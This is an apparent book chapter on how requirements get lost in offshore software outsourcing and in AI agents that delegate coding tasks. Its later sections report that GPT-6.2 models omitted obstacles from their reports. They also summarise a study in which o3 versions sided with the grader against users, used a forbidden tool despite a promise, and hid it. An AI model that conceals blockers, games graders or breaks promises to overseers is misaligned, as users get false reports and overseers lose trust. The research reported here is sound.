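The strongest contrary evidence comes from Microsoft. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied Windows Vista, which a few thousand developers wrote in 59 buildings on three continents. The researchers looked up who had changed each of Vista's more than 3,000 program files, where those people worked, and how many failures occurred in the six months after release.

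The researchers counted a file as distributed if no single region accounted for at least three quarters of the changes. Distributed files had 9.2% more failures than the others. When they allowed for the number of developers who had worked on each file, the difference fell to 4.6% and was no longer quite statistically significant.

The results are odder when broken down by distance. The table compares each group with files that people in a single building had written.

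| Where the developers worked | Difference in failures | After allowing for number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Different buildings, one cafeteria | +15.1% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Different cafeterias, one campus | +16.3% | +3.9% |
| Different campuses, one area | +12.6% | +6.3% |
| Different areas, one continent | +2.6% (not significant) | +8.3% (not significant) |
| Different continents | −5.1% | −3.9% (not significant) |

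Files that developers on different continents had written together did slightly better than files from one building. The researchers found no important differences between the two groups in size, complexity, test coverage and other measures, which suggests that managers had not sent the easy files abroad.

The Lucent results suggest some caution about the last column. If distance brings more people into the work, controlling for the number of people removes part of the harm the researchers wanted to measure, and the 9.2% may be the better estimate of the total harm. Even that is small compared with Lucent's delays.

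The way Microsoft arranged the work may explain this. Experienced engineers, most of them originally from India, moved from the American headquarters to the Indian site early on. Teams talked daily and took turns staying late or coming in early for the calls. All sites used the same tools and had worked together for years, and no site had reason to fear that another's success would lead to its own closure. Developers combined their code continually, so they found mismatches early. Each piece of code had one clear owner from design to maintenance, and on average a single engineer had made 49% of the changes to a file. Bird and colleagues do not claim to show which of these practices helped.

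So Vista doesn't settle the argument over modular division. Strong ownership is a form of modular division, but Microsoft also paid for a lot of contact between sites. Motorola used a similar mixture when developers in several countries built a mobile network system with fewer defects than the industry average. According to Bird and colleagues, that project's main lessons were to use liaisons and to give each site responsibility for whole components throughout their life.

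The Vista result is also weaker evidence about requirements than about bugs. The researchers counted failures to perform a required function, and a program that correctly counts 30 days from the wrong date might never fail in that sense. Microsoft's sites also belonged to one company with shared managers. An earlier study of the same product, *The influence of organizational structure on software quality* by Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, found that measures of organisational complexity predicted which parts would fail. Bird and colleagues conclude that organisational differences are a much stronger sign of poor quality than geography, as Conway's law would predict. This is bad news for outsourcing, because a client and its supplier are separate organisations even when they are close together. The researchers say they have no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project.

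### Sticky information and where to cut

Some boundaries are easier to work across than others. Kumar, van Fenema and von Glinow (2009), in *Offshoring and the global distribution of work*, argue that the usual ways of classifying how tasks depend on each other date from the 1960s and 1970s and no longer fit work spread around the world. They add the concepts of handoffs, "integration interdependence" and the "stickiness" of information. Integration matters because parts may be useless until they fit together, as an engine block is without the rest of the car.

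Information is sticky when it takes a lot of effort to pass on in a form the recipient can use. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a gourmet discussing a meal with a sommelier or waiter at an expensive restaurant. A cheeseburger order, by contrast, can be written on a slip of paper without losing anything. In the late-customers project, the table of names, amounts and dates is like the cheeseburger order, while the accounts office's reasons for leaving a customer alone are more like the gourmet's discussion.

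This suggests dividing a project at points where the information that must cross the boundary is not sticky. It also shows a weakness in dividing work by stage, the most common offshore arrangement. If one group writes the specification, another writes the code and a third tests it, nearly everything about what "late" means has to cross two boundaries. If one group does all three for the part that decides who is late, only the table has to cross a boundary. The client still has to explain its needs to the supplier, however the supplier divides the work.

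Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj (2014), in *Efficacy of R&D work in offshore captive centers*, provide some evidence on which work is suited to being divided. They surveyed 132 research and development centres that foreign multinationals owned in India, so suppliers' incentives complicated the results less. A manager at each centre reported how much effort had gone into making one important project's tasks separable and how much information the project shared with other sites, and rated how well it had met its targets.

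In projects that depended heavily on work elsewhere, effort spent dividing the work was associated with better performance only if the tasks were routine or people could follow written procedures to do them. Otherwise, it was associated with worse performance. Sharing information was associated with better performance on average, and helped most when the centre was unfamiliar with the work.

One drug company used both approaches. Its Indian staff handled data from field trials, including reports of side effects, on their own and submitted the results in a standard format. For new treatments for diseases such as malaria and dengue, the company instead invested in communication with other sites.

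The managers judged their own projects, and the survey measured how much effort companies spent dividing the work rather than how well they divided it. Companies also tended to spend more effort dividing unfamiliar work, so some of the poor results may reflect hard projects. The researchers' 15 interviews suggest that companies chose an approach to suit the task, but they cannot show that the choice caused the results. Still, the pattern is consistent with what happened at Lucent, where the department tried to settle the boundaries of a product it did not yet understand.

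### What each added link in a chain does

Dividing work often lengthens the chain between the client and the person who writes the code. Suppose each requirement has a probability $k$ of surviving a handoff intact. If losses at different handoffs are independent and nobody repairs them, the share that survives $n$ handoffs is

$$S = k^n.$$

With $k = 0.95$ (an invented figure), about 86% of requirements survive the three handoffs from the clerk to her manager, then to the supplier's team lead, and then to the developer. A fourth handoff lowers this to 81%.

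*Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 15 people from different teams at a European software company with more than 900 employees. Most teams had no contact with customers. They received requirements from a "product owner", who received them from a product management group. The paper reports that information could become distorted at every handover, and more so the further a team was from the customer. Sometimes a team received only the name of a feature. One interviewee was on his third product owner in three years and complained that these owners did not know the product.

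But the researchers did not follow individual requirements along the chain. To illustrate distortion, they quote someone who says he has no direct contact with customers, which shows only that distortion could occur. Their study therefore gives no estimate of $k$.

An extra link can also help. *Two-Stage Offshoring* (Holmström Olsson, Ó Conchúir and colleagues, 2008) examines two American companies whose Irish sites received work from the United States and passed some of it on to Asia. In one project at the first company, a financial firm, the Americans had originally dealt directly with India. The company added the Irish site to make communication more efficient, since its working day overlapped with both other sites' working days. An Irish employee also thought the Indian staff were more comfortable calling Ireland for help than calling the United States.

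If $k_0$ is the chance that a requirement survives the direct handoff, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the chances for the two shorter ones, the bridge reduces loss when

$$k_1 k_2 > k_0.$$

Two handoffs that each preserve 92% of requirements together preserve about 85%, which is better than a single handoff that preserves 80%. So adding an intermediary has to make each handoff considerably better than the direct one. An intermediary who also repairs errors, as the carmaker's coordinators did, can improve the result further.

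The two companies used their bridges differently. At the financial firm, developers at all three sites were in regular contact and thought of themselves as one team. The second company, a chip manufacturer, kept the sites' work as separate as possible and left most communication to managers. It made agreed requirements hard to change, which protected the boundaries between teams. The sites still had to meet in person, usually in Ireland, to put the parts together. One of its managers doubted that the bridge was worth the trouble for everyday engineering. He did 80% of his communication with India by email, and thought the Americans might as well email India themselves and wait four hours for an answer.

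Holmström Olsson and colleagues did not measure how many requirements were lost on either route, and both companies were passing work between their own sites. Their interviews suggest why $k$ might improve with time. Irish staff said that requirements for a new site had to be very detailed but could become looser as people learned what the site could do.

### Agents that divide a task among other agents

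An AI agent can now create this kind of chain in seconds. A lead agent receives the manager's request for a list of late customers, splits it up, and writes instructions for other agents. One might write the code that selects invoices, another the code that sends the list, and a third the tests. Each often starts with only the instructions the lead agent wrote for it. If those instructions omit the $50 limit, the requirement is lost, just as it was when the team lead's ticket left it out.

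*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how such losses could spread between AI agents. The researchers borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They argue that present AI systems have a wide zone because a model generally complies unless a request sets off its safety training. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a slight misreading by B can therefore reach C unchallenged, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router". A capable lead agent may also overestimate what the next agent knows and give it too little instruction.

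They propose adding some friction, so that an agent notices when a request is permissible but ambiguous in its context, and then questions the sender or asks a person to check. They also argue that delegation means more than splitting up a task, because someone has to assign responsibility and authority for each part. Microsoft's practice of giving each piece of code a clear owner had a similar purpose.

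This proposal is based on analogy, and Tomašev and colleagues do not measure how much intent is lost between agents. A researcher could easily measure this by sending the same 20 requirements through chains of two, three and five agents many times and counting how many reach the finished program. That would give a direct estimate of $k$, which the offshore studies never obtained.

Clear interfaces solve part of the problem for agents, for the same reason they help people. Agents can also integrate their components every few minutes instead of waiting months for an integration stage, which should expose many of the mismatches that Lucent's developers found so late. This works only if the agents test against each other's real code, because an agent that tests against a simulator it wrote itself can repeat Lucent's mistake. Even with real code, if the lead agent has misread the 30 days, all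 the components can work together and still use the wrong date.

Some requirements also apply only to the work as a whole. If a report has to be produced in under a minute, two agents can each write a program that takes 50 seconds and think they have met the limit. The lead agent has to account for this when it divides the work, for example by giving each of the others a share of the minute.

The more serious difficulty is that modular design works by keeping information from people who do not need it, and it is hard to know in advance who will need it. An agent told only to select unpaid invoices might see the D's in the comment field and have no reason to think they matter. If it also knew that the clerk would phone everyone on the list, it would be more likely to ask about them. Lead agents could pass on the original request with each part of the task, so that an agent could still find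 a requirement dropped from its instructions. This adds little reading when the request is a few sentences long, but with a 50-page specification, every agent would have to read all of it, and most of the saving from dividing the work would be lost.

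## How contracts and status keep suppliers from speaking up

A developer who sees the D's in the rental company's records may well suspect they mean something, but she may not ask, because a question could delay a fixed-price job, make her team lead look careless, or annoy the manager who wrote the specification. According to this explanation of requirements loss, some intent is lost even though someone at the supplier sees the gap, because asking, objecting or reporting trouble has bad consequences for that person.

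If this is right, it limits how much the other remedies can help. An implementation proposal has a row for open issues, but somebody has to be willing to fill it in. A fortnightly demonstration doesn't help much if the developers avoid showing the client the part they're worried about.

### Who pays for a question

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on its behalf. (Here "agent" means anyone hired to do something, a use much older than AI agents.) Trouble arises when the two want different things and the agent knows something the principal can't easily check. The second condition is called information asymmetry. For example, a homeowner who can't see under the tiles has to take the roofer's word for what is there.

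Suppose a developer notices gap $i$ in a specification. As before, $p_i$ is the probability that it causes trouble and $r_i$ is the cost of putting it right. Let $a$ be what it costs the supplier to raise the matter, including any embarrassment, and let $s$ be the share of the repair bill that the supplier would have to pay. A supplier that considers only its own costs will speak up when

$$a < s\,p_i r_i,$$

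but if the client can answer easily, the two sides together gain whenever $a < p_i r_i$. Say a question costs the supplier $100, and the gap has an even chance of causing $1,000 of rework. Asking is clearly worthwhile overall, since it costs $100 and saves $500 on average. But a supplier that would pay only a tenth of the bill saves itself $50, so it keeps quiet.

The contract largely determines $s$. Under a fixed price, the supplier pays to correct departures from the specification, so it has good reason to ask about an unclear sentence but much less reason to ask about the letter D, which the specification never mentions. The client may have to pay for that correction as a change, in which case the supplier earns money from the gap. Under time and materials, the client usually pays for the extra hours either way. A supplier hoping for further work might point out a mistake to impress the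 client, or might keep quiet for fear of seeming difficult.

### Innovating or doing as told

Low status can make it hard to speak up even without a contract. Levina and Vaast (2008), in *Innovating or Doing as Told?*, studied a large financial services firm that sent complex software work to several countries, including India and Russia. Some of the offshore centres belonged to the firm and others to outside suppliers. Offshore staff had far fewer resources than their onshore colleagues, and the resulting status differences hindered collaboration. An engineer with low status has little standing to say that an instruction is wrong.

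Levina and Vaast found that differences between countries inhibited collaboration more than whether a centre belonged to the firm or to an outside supplier. The firm treated both kinds of centre similarly. If fear of losing a contract were the main problem, the firm's own centres should have found collaboration much easier than the suppliers did. Some onshore managers used their position and resources to reduce the status differences, which suggests that a client can lower $a$ without renegotiating anything. However, the evidence comes from one firm and concerns collaboration in general, not counts of lost requirements.

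### Trust and what each side knows

For *An Empirical Evaluation of Client-Vendor Relationships in Indian Software Outsourcing Companies* (2006), Oza interviewed Indian suppliers and their clients, and distinguished between gaining a client's trust and keeping it. In a journal article from the same research, Oza and colleagues reported that suppliers gained trust mainly through experience and references from earlier clients. The suppliers considered this trust fragile and kept it through such things as transparency, honesty and commitment.

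These answers suggest opposing incentives. A supplier that depends on references has a reason to avoid quarrels with its present client, but it also has a reason to report problems, because a client who discovers hidden trouble may never trust it again. Interviews are a poor way to find out which incentive is stronger, because a supplier asked about trust will probably mention honesty whether or not its engineers feel free to report bad news.

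*Intra-organizational information asymmetry in offshore ISD outsourcing* (Maduka Nuwangi, Sedera and colleagues, 2014) surveyed projects in which suppliers subcontracted parts of the work. Principals and agents differed significantly on how clear the requirements were, how much knowledge of the field they shared and how well they communicated. This fits the idea that one side sees problems that the other doesn't. But people can disagree about whether a document is clear even if nobody kept quiet, because the party that wrote it may be too familiar with it to notice what is missing.

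### What choosing by price did on a marketplace

Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian software researcher, used project records instead of interviews in *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace*. He analysed 785,325 small projects from 2001 to 2012 on vWorker, a website where clients posted software tasks and suppliers bid for them. In 90% of the projects the two sides were in different countries, and they typically never met. Nearly all the contracts had a fixed price, and clients did not have to pay if the quality of the work was too low.

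He counted a project as failed if it started but was never completed, or if the client rated the supplier 3 ("poor") or lower out of 10. By this definition, 14% of projects failed, and about four fifths of those were cancelled. The failure rate is only a rough guide to requirements loss. Clients cancel projects for many reasons, and a late-customers report that included the eleven disputed customers would still count as a success if the clerk's manager rated it 8.

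Jørgensen's statistical model used only facts known at the start of a project, and it correctly identified 74% of the failures and 67% of the other projects. With a failure rate of 14%, about 27% of the projects the model marked as risky would fail, compared with about 6% of the rest. Projects were much less likely to fail when the client and supplier had worked together before, or when few of the supplier's earlier projects had failed. The client's characteristics mattered almost as much as the supplier's.

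The data fit three explanations for why previous collaboration appears to help. People may find it easier to question someone they know, a returning supplier knows more about the client's business, and clients tend to return to suppliers whose work they liked.

The risk of failure also rose when clients emphasized low price more. Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, a separate analysis of almost 4.8 million bids on the same marketplace, reached the same conclusion. Even if cheap suppliers are less skilled, that is unlikely to fully explain the higher risk, because the failure model already accounted for their ratings, past failures and test results. A low price also leaves less time for questions, which raises $a$.

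There is another possibility, which is that the lowest bidder is often the one who has misunderstood the job. Suppose six suppliers, about the average number of bidders on vWorker, each bid what they expect the work to cost. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest bid falls below the true cost by an average of

$$1.27\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 30% of the true cost (an invented figure), the lowest bid is about 38% too low. A supplier can bid too low by missing a requirement. One who noticed the D's and allowed two days to deal with them would lose to one who missed them, so even before there is a contract, a client who chooses by price can punish a supplier for seeing a gap.

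Clients on the marketplace were also reluctant to speak up. The median of suppliers' average ratings was 9.86 out of 10, and written comments showed that some clients gave an 8 ("good") or a 9 ("very good") when they were quite dissatisfied. Suppliers rated clients as well, which may have encouraged politeness. Studies that measure success by satisfaction scores therefore probably miss some requirements loss.

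### What culture explains

National culture may partly explain why suppliers stay silent, since engineers from some countries are said to dislike contradicting a superior. But the research supports this explanation less strongly than its popularity suggests.

*Global Software Development* (Marinho, Luna and Beecham, 2018) reviewed 19 studies and collected 12 recommended practices for dealing with cultural differences. Seven of the studies mentioned visits to other sites, for instance, and six mentioned looking out for cultural misunderstandings in requirements. The researchers point out that these counts show how common a recommendation is, not how important it is. The counts also can't show whether a practice made anyone more willing to object. Because the researchers searched for papers containing the phrase "cultural differences", they would have missed a study that attributed suppliers'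 silence to the terms of a contract instead.

Some of the reviewed studies recommend using social psychologist Geert Hofstede's country scores, which include a measure of how far people accept unequal power. A country score is an average, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular developer will question a particular manager.

The larger problem is that nationality usually overlaps with other factors. An Indian engineer in an offshore study is often also the paid supplier, the junior partner and the person working in a second language, and any of these could make someone hesitate to speak up. Even the country differences that Levina and Vaast found need not be cultural, because a person's country also affects their pay, time zone and distance from whoever controls the budget.

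A better test would keep nationality fixed and vary the relationship. The Irish bridge is a small example, because the Indian staff who reportedly found it easier to call Ireland than the United States had the same culture in both calls. The vWorker records could support a larger test. India was the marketplace's biggest source of suppliers and one of its ten biggest sources of clients, so a researcher could compare how Indians behaved as suppliers and as clients.

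### Silence without cheating

The German bank projects count against the harshest version of the principal-agent explanation, because the extra costs there came mostly from missing knowledge, not opportunism. But even an engineer who works hard and wants the project to succeed may not tell a client that the specification makes no sense. The bank's staff did complain that questions went unasked, but a client can't tell from silence whether an engineer is reluctant to ask or hasn't noticed a gap. Most plausibly, missing knowledge caused most of the errors, and reluctance to ask let some of them go further before anyone caught them. Penalties could increase that reluctance, because admitting a problem may then cost the supplier money.

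### Agents that leave out the obstacle

An AI agent's behaviour depends on rewards it received in training, even though it has no career to protect or next contract to win. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually an automated process) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores work that looks finished higher than work with a note about a missing file, the model may learn to leave out the note.

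OpenAI reported omissions of this kind in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

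For the rental company, the missing file could be the record of payments. An agent that can't open it might build the list from invoices alone and report that the list is ready. The clerk would then phone customers who have already paid. Recognising the problem with the letter D takes knowledge of the business, but here the agent only has to report that it couldn't open the file.

The effect of the added instructions suggests that the models could often have mentioned the obstacle and didn't, although the instructions may also have made them check more carefully. Either way, adding an instruction is a much easier remedy than most clients have with a human supplier, because telling a nervous team lead to report every problem doesn't remove her reasons for being nervous.

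The tests don't establish why the newer models did worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that training for graders is partly to blame. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement rather than an experimental finding. Shorter output could also explain the results. OpenAI advertises that both models use fewer output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), and a model that writes shorter reports may drop the awkward parts along with the padding.

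### Training that teaches models to please the grader

There is better evidence for the general claim that training can teach models to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, addresses a problem that clients would recognise. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that pleases the grader behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what the grader rewards differ from what the user wants.

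They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For the other copy, they claimed the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ is how often the model used a style when it had learned that the grader liked it, and $R_2$ is how often it did so when it had learned that users liked it and the grader didn't, then

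$$R_1 - R_2$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The researchers avoided simply stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law alike. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

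A second experiment was closer to the problem of silence. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

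The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first row for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. In one transcript, the late version reasoned about how the grader would score it, used the forbidden tool and did not tell the user. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common this kind of reasoning was. But they found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

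The late version had already broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they had not simply made it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it stop. That is encouraging if the people who train models can reliably reward honest reports, but less so for a client, who can't see what the grader rewarded.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the products people use. The size of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues took two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks and compared them with the originals. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, while in the other it rose only from 2 to 15. The study therefore shows that training can create a conflict of interest in a system with no commercial interests, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.2's silence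 came from such a conflict.

Reading an agent's written reasoning won't always reveal the conflict. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of a model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. A more direct check is to remove the payments file, run the late-customers task 20 times and count how many final reports mention that the file is missing.

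## Whether an AI agent resembles an offshore supplier

Programmers disagree about how closely an AI agent resembles an offshore supplier. Some say that anyone who has managed an offshore project already knows how to manage an agent. Others say that agents eliminate most of the difficulties of offshore work.

### The case for a close likeness

The blog post *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* argues that clients have the same job whether they delegate to an offshore team or an AI agent. Even with smart, motivated offshore teams in the 2000s, distance, time zones and conflicting incentives meant clients got good results only if they could specify what they wanted and check what they received. Asking for "a login system" was not enough. Clients had to define acceptance criteria, split the work into pieces small enough to review, and read the returned code, because code that only looked right could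 cause months of trouble. The post recommends the same routine for agents, with delivery in stages so that mistakes don't build up. It also points out that programmers used to learn what a problem involved while they wrote the code, so a client who delegates the coding has to learn this separately.

*AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, an essay from early 2025, compares AI coding with the "waterfall" approach, in which each stage of a project added detail to the document from the stage before. The essay argues that waterfall failed because people don't know what they want, so small errors at the start grew at every stage. Some projects succeeded anyway because developers talked to each other and ignored instructions that were plainly wrong. The essay warns that companies replacing developers with AI will lose these corrections.

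If that diagnosis is right, a more capable agent won't solve the problem, because the clerk will still be using "late" in two senses. But the essay's remedy is to take small steps and get feedback on each, sometimes many times a day, and each step takes much less work with an agent. So the argument also supports people who reject the comparison between agents and offshore suppliers.

### The case against it

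LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) describes an entrepreneur, Patrick Husting, who had hired offshore developers for 15 years. He used a coding agent to rewrite the ride-tracking feature of his horse-riding app in a different programming framework. He had expected the rewrite to take weeks, but the agent got everything right almost on the first try. When a developer he had worked with for ten years asked for more projects, Husting turned him down.

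People on this side of the argument care less about getting the first attempt right than about losing little time if it is wrong. They see a wrong attempt as a quick way to find out what someone wanted. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. One said they now check three or four approaches before committing, instead of taking the first plausible one. Another said they can show stakeholders a working prototype within hours, when even a sketch of the screens used to take a few weeks.

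Husting's project was a favourable case because he was both the client and the judge, and the old app already showed what the new one should do. The rental company, by contrast, has no earlier late-customers report to copy. The Microsoft answers are self-reports to a question that encouraged positive responses, and only 7.9% of them mentioned wider exploration of this kind.

The two sides are mostly talking about different costs. An agent can know as little about the client's business as any supplier and still be a better bargain if correcting it is cheap. The cost of correction depends on the price of another attempt, what the agent remembers between tasks, and how much it can learn by reading.

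### When another attempt costs less than a better specification

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $0.20 for input re-read from a cache, and $40 for output. At those prices, a run in which an agent takes in two million tokens, 90% of them from the cache, and produces 25,000 would cost about $3. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured average costs of $0.12 to $1.51 per task with older models.

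Let $W$ be the cost of writing the instructions, $n$ the number of attempts, $a$ the price of each attempt, and $c$ the cost of the client's time to check it and say what is wrong. The total is $W + n(a+c)$. If a short request costs $W_1$ and takes $n_1$ attempts, while a careful specification costs $W_2$ and takes $n_2$, the short request is cheaper when

$$(n_1-n_2)(a+c) < W_2-W_1.$$

This example uses invented figures for the late-customers report. The office's time costs $1 a minute, and each attempt costs $3. A short request takes 5 minutes to write and needs four attempts, while a careful specification takes an hour and needs two.

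| Time to check each attempt | Total with a short request | Total with a careful specification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $57 | $86 |
| 24.5 minutes | $115 | $115 |
| 40 minutes | $177 | $146 |

Retrying a short request is cheaper than writing a full specification only if the client can check each attempt in less than 24.5 minutes. Making the agent free would raise that threshold only to 27.5 minutes, so a further fall in the price of agents would barely change the decision. If an offshore supplier charged $200 for each attempt, the short request would save $55 of writing but add $400 in attempts, so the advice to specify fully was sound at offshore prices.

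Speed helps too, though an agent doesn't always answer within minutes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports that eight demanding tasks took OpenAI's Codex between 7 and 20 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged about 45 minutes on tasks from a project whose full set of tests takes over 20 minutes to run. These times are still much shorter than the days Lucent's developers waited for an answer from another site.

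How long a check takes depends on the mistake. The clerk will spot a disputed customer's name at once, but she is much less likely to notice that the program has wrongly left a customer out, because there is no name to recognise. If the program mistakenly counts 30 days from the invoice date, the list is only slightly longer and the extra names look plausible. To catch either of these last two mistakes, she would have to go through the invoices herself, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

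Trying again also needs new information when the agent is missing a rule. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that running the same coding task twice with a small model changed the outcome about one time in five. The model solved about half the tasks, so if the changes went equally in both directions, a rerun would turn roughly a fifth of the failures into successes. A rerun can help with careless slips, but it won't supply a rule that nobody has told the agent. For that, the clerk has to look at the list and object to something.

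The example also assumes that a wrong attempt does no harm, but an agent that emailed the customers itself could do damage on its first try. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible and recommend tighter control over such tasks. They expect negotiating with an AI to be cheaper than with a person when the work is routine and easy to monitor, but they think the cost of monitoring and assurance could make a human cheaper for critical work. In the notation above, $c$ could grow by more than $a$ falls.

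### A supplier whose whole staff leaves after each task

By default, an agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic, which compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. This is an extreme form of the staff turnover that troubled the German bank.

Replacing an agent's memory is much faster, though. A new engineer may need weeks with someone who knows the work, while a new session can read a page of notes in seconds. The office could explain the D's once, in a file that every later session can read. The comparison with staff turnover therefore makes agents look worse than they are where the knowledge fits in a note, but it is about right where it doesn't.

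Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a case where the comparison does fit. He built a small project with two interchangeable login modules and a team decision, stated nowhere in the code, about which one to use. In one session an agent recorded the decision in a note, and in a later session a fresh agent had to choose a module. Agents without the note chose wrongly in all five runs with a strong model and all five with a weak one, while agents with the note never did. Muku attributes the errors to an information gap that no amount of reasoning can close.

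The 100% error rate is odd, because agents described the choice as a tie, and ten random guesses would all be wrong only about once in a thousand times. Both models probably tended to pick the same module. If the team had approved that module instead, the agents might have made no errors even without the note. The perfect score with the note is therefore more informative than the size of the improvement. Muku also built the tool that stored the note, and the decision was very simple to write down.

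Many teams keep such notes in a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which an agent reads when it starts work. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written context files, and on 300 tasks from better-known repositories that had none. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files written by the agents' own models raised the cost by 20 to 23% and slightly lowered the success rate, though that drop could also be chance.

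The agents followed the context files. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the code did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that an agent couldn't get from the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions.

Khatri found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed in 59% without one and 57% with one. Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one, the accepted solution renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent's code tried again after a failure. If the task description left that choice open, a client would call this a missing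 requirement rather than a lack of skill. The study was also small enough to miss a 30-point difference in success almost half the time.

These results are compatible with Muku's because the two larger studies had little lost intent to recover. Many of the original task descriptions in Gloaguen and colleagues' study were too vague to test, and some were empty, so the researchers had a model rewrite each one to specify the expected behaviour, using the finished code change as a guide. This made the tests fair, but it also filled gaps that a note about the client's habits might have filled. A file should add little if it repeats what the code already shows, but a line explaining the letter D could make the difference between a usable report and an unusable one.

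Memory that builds up automatically has a mixed record. In *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026), agents working on eight real bugs found the file responsible in 21 of 24 trials when they had notes from another model's earlier session, and in 6 of 24 when they could only search the code. *CoReMem* (2026) reports 41% more solved tasks per token from a memory that points to places in the code and to checks the agent can run. Both results concern navigating a project, which the agent could have done by reading for longer.

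Choosing what to remember is harder. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 tasks for which the researchers had already found a helpful piece of past experience. Giving that experience to five other models raised the success rate of four of them by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically clear. When four existing memory systems had to select useful experience from the history themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than having no memory. The main fault was that the systems supplied too much raw transcript. A client searching a departing supplier's files has a similar problem, because one important sentence may be among thousands of irrelevant ones.

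### What an agent can find out by reading

Suppliers can read code too, but the engineers on the bank's FRONTEND project still needed constant explanations. Clients can now afford to have more code read. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey said they could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. More than a third of the answers mentioned faster learning or understanding, but nobody tested whether these developers understood the code as well as they thought.

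Muku has better evidence that models can find a fact in a large amount of code. He hid the current format for payments halfway through a codebase, among four misleading alternatives. A strong and a weak model both picked the right format with up to 100,000 tokens to read, and the strong one also did so with about 280,000. This is encouraging about agents' reliability on long inputs, at least when they are looking for one definite fact.

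But an agent reads only its own copy of the code. In another of Muku's experiments, one agent changed invoice amounts from dollars to whole cents while a second agent, working in a separate copy, wrote a program to add invoices up. The two pieces of code combined without any warning, but the totals were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs when it knew nothing of the change, and in all 15 when it was told only that a colleague might be editing something. When the second agent was told the exact change in advance, and its work was merged after the first agent's, all 15 runs succeeded. Muku changed the timing and the detail of the message together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Lucent's developers had the same trouble with assumptions about each other's components, even though they could read code.

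Code also shows what a program does, but not whether anyone still wants it to do that. An agent might have recovered many of the business rules the bank had forgotten, perhaps in an afternoon, but someone at the bank would still have had to decide which to keep. Reading would help much more with some of the five requirements in the late-customers example than with others.

| What the office wants | Where an agent could find it |
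|---|---|
| Count the 30 days from the due date | In the code for payment reminders, if it counts the same way |
| Leave out debts under $50 | In the specification, if the agent receives all of it |
| Leave out invoices marked D | The mark is in the records, but its meaning is known only to the accounts staff |
| Use 45 days instead of 30 | In the minutes of an internal meeting, if anyone took and shared them |
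| One meaning of "late" | Nowhere, until the clerk decides |

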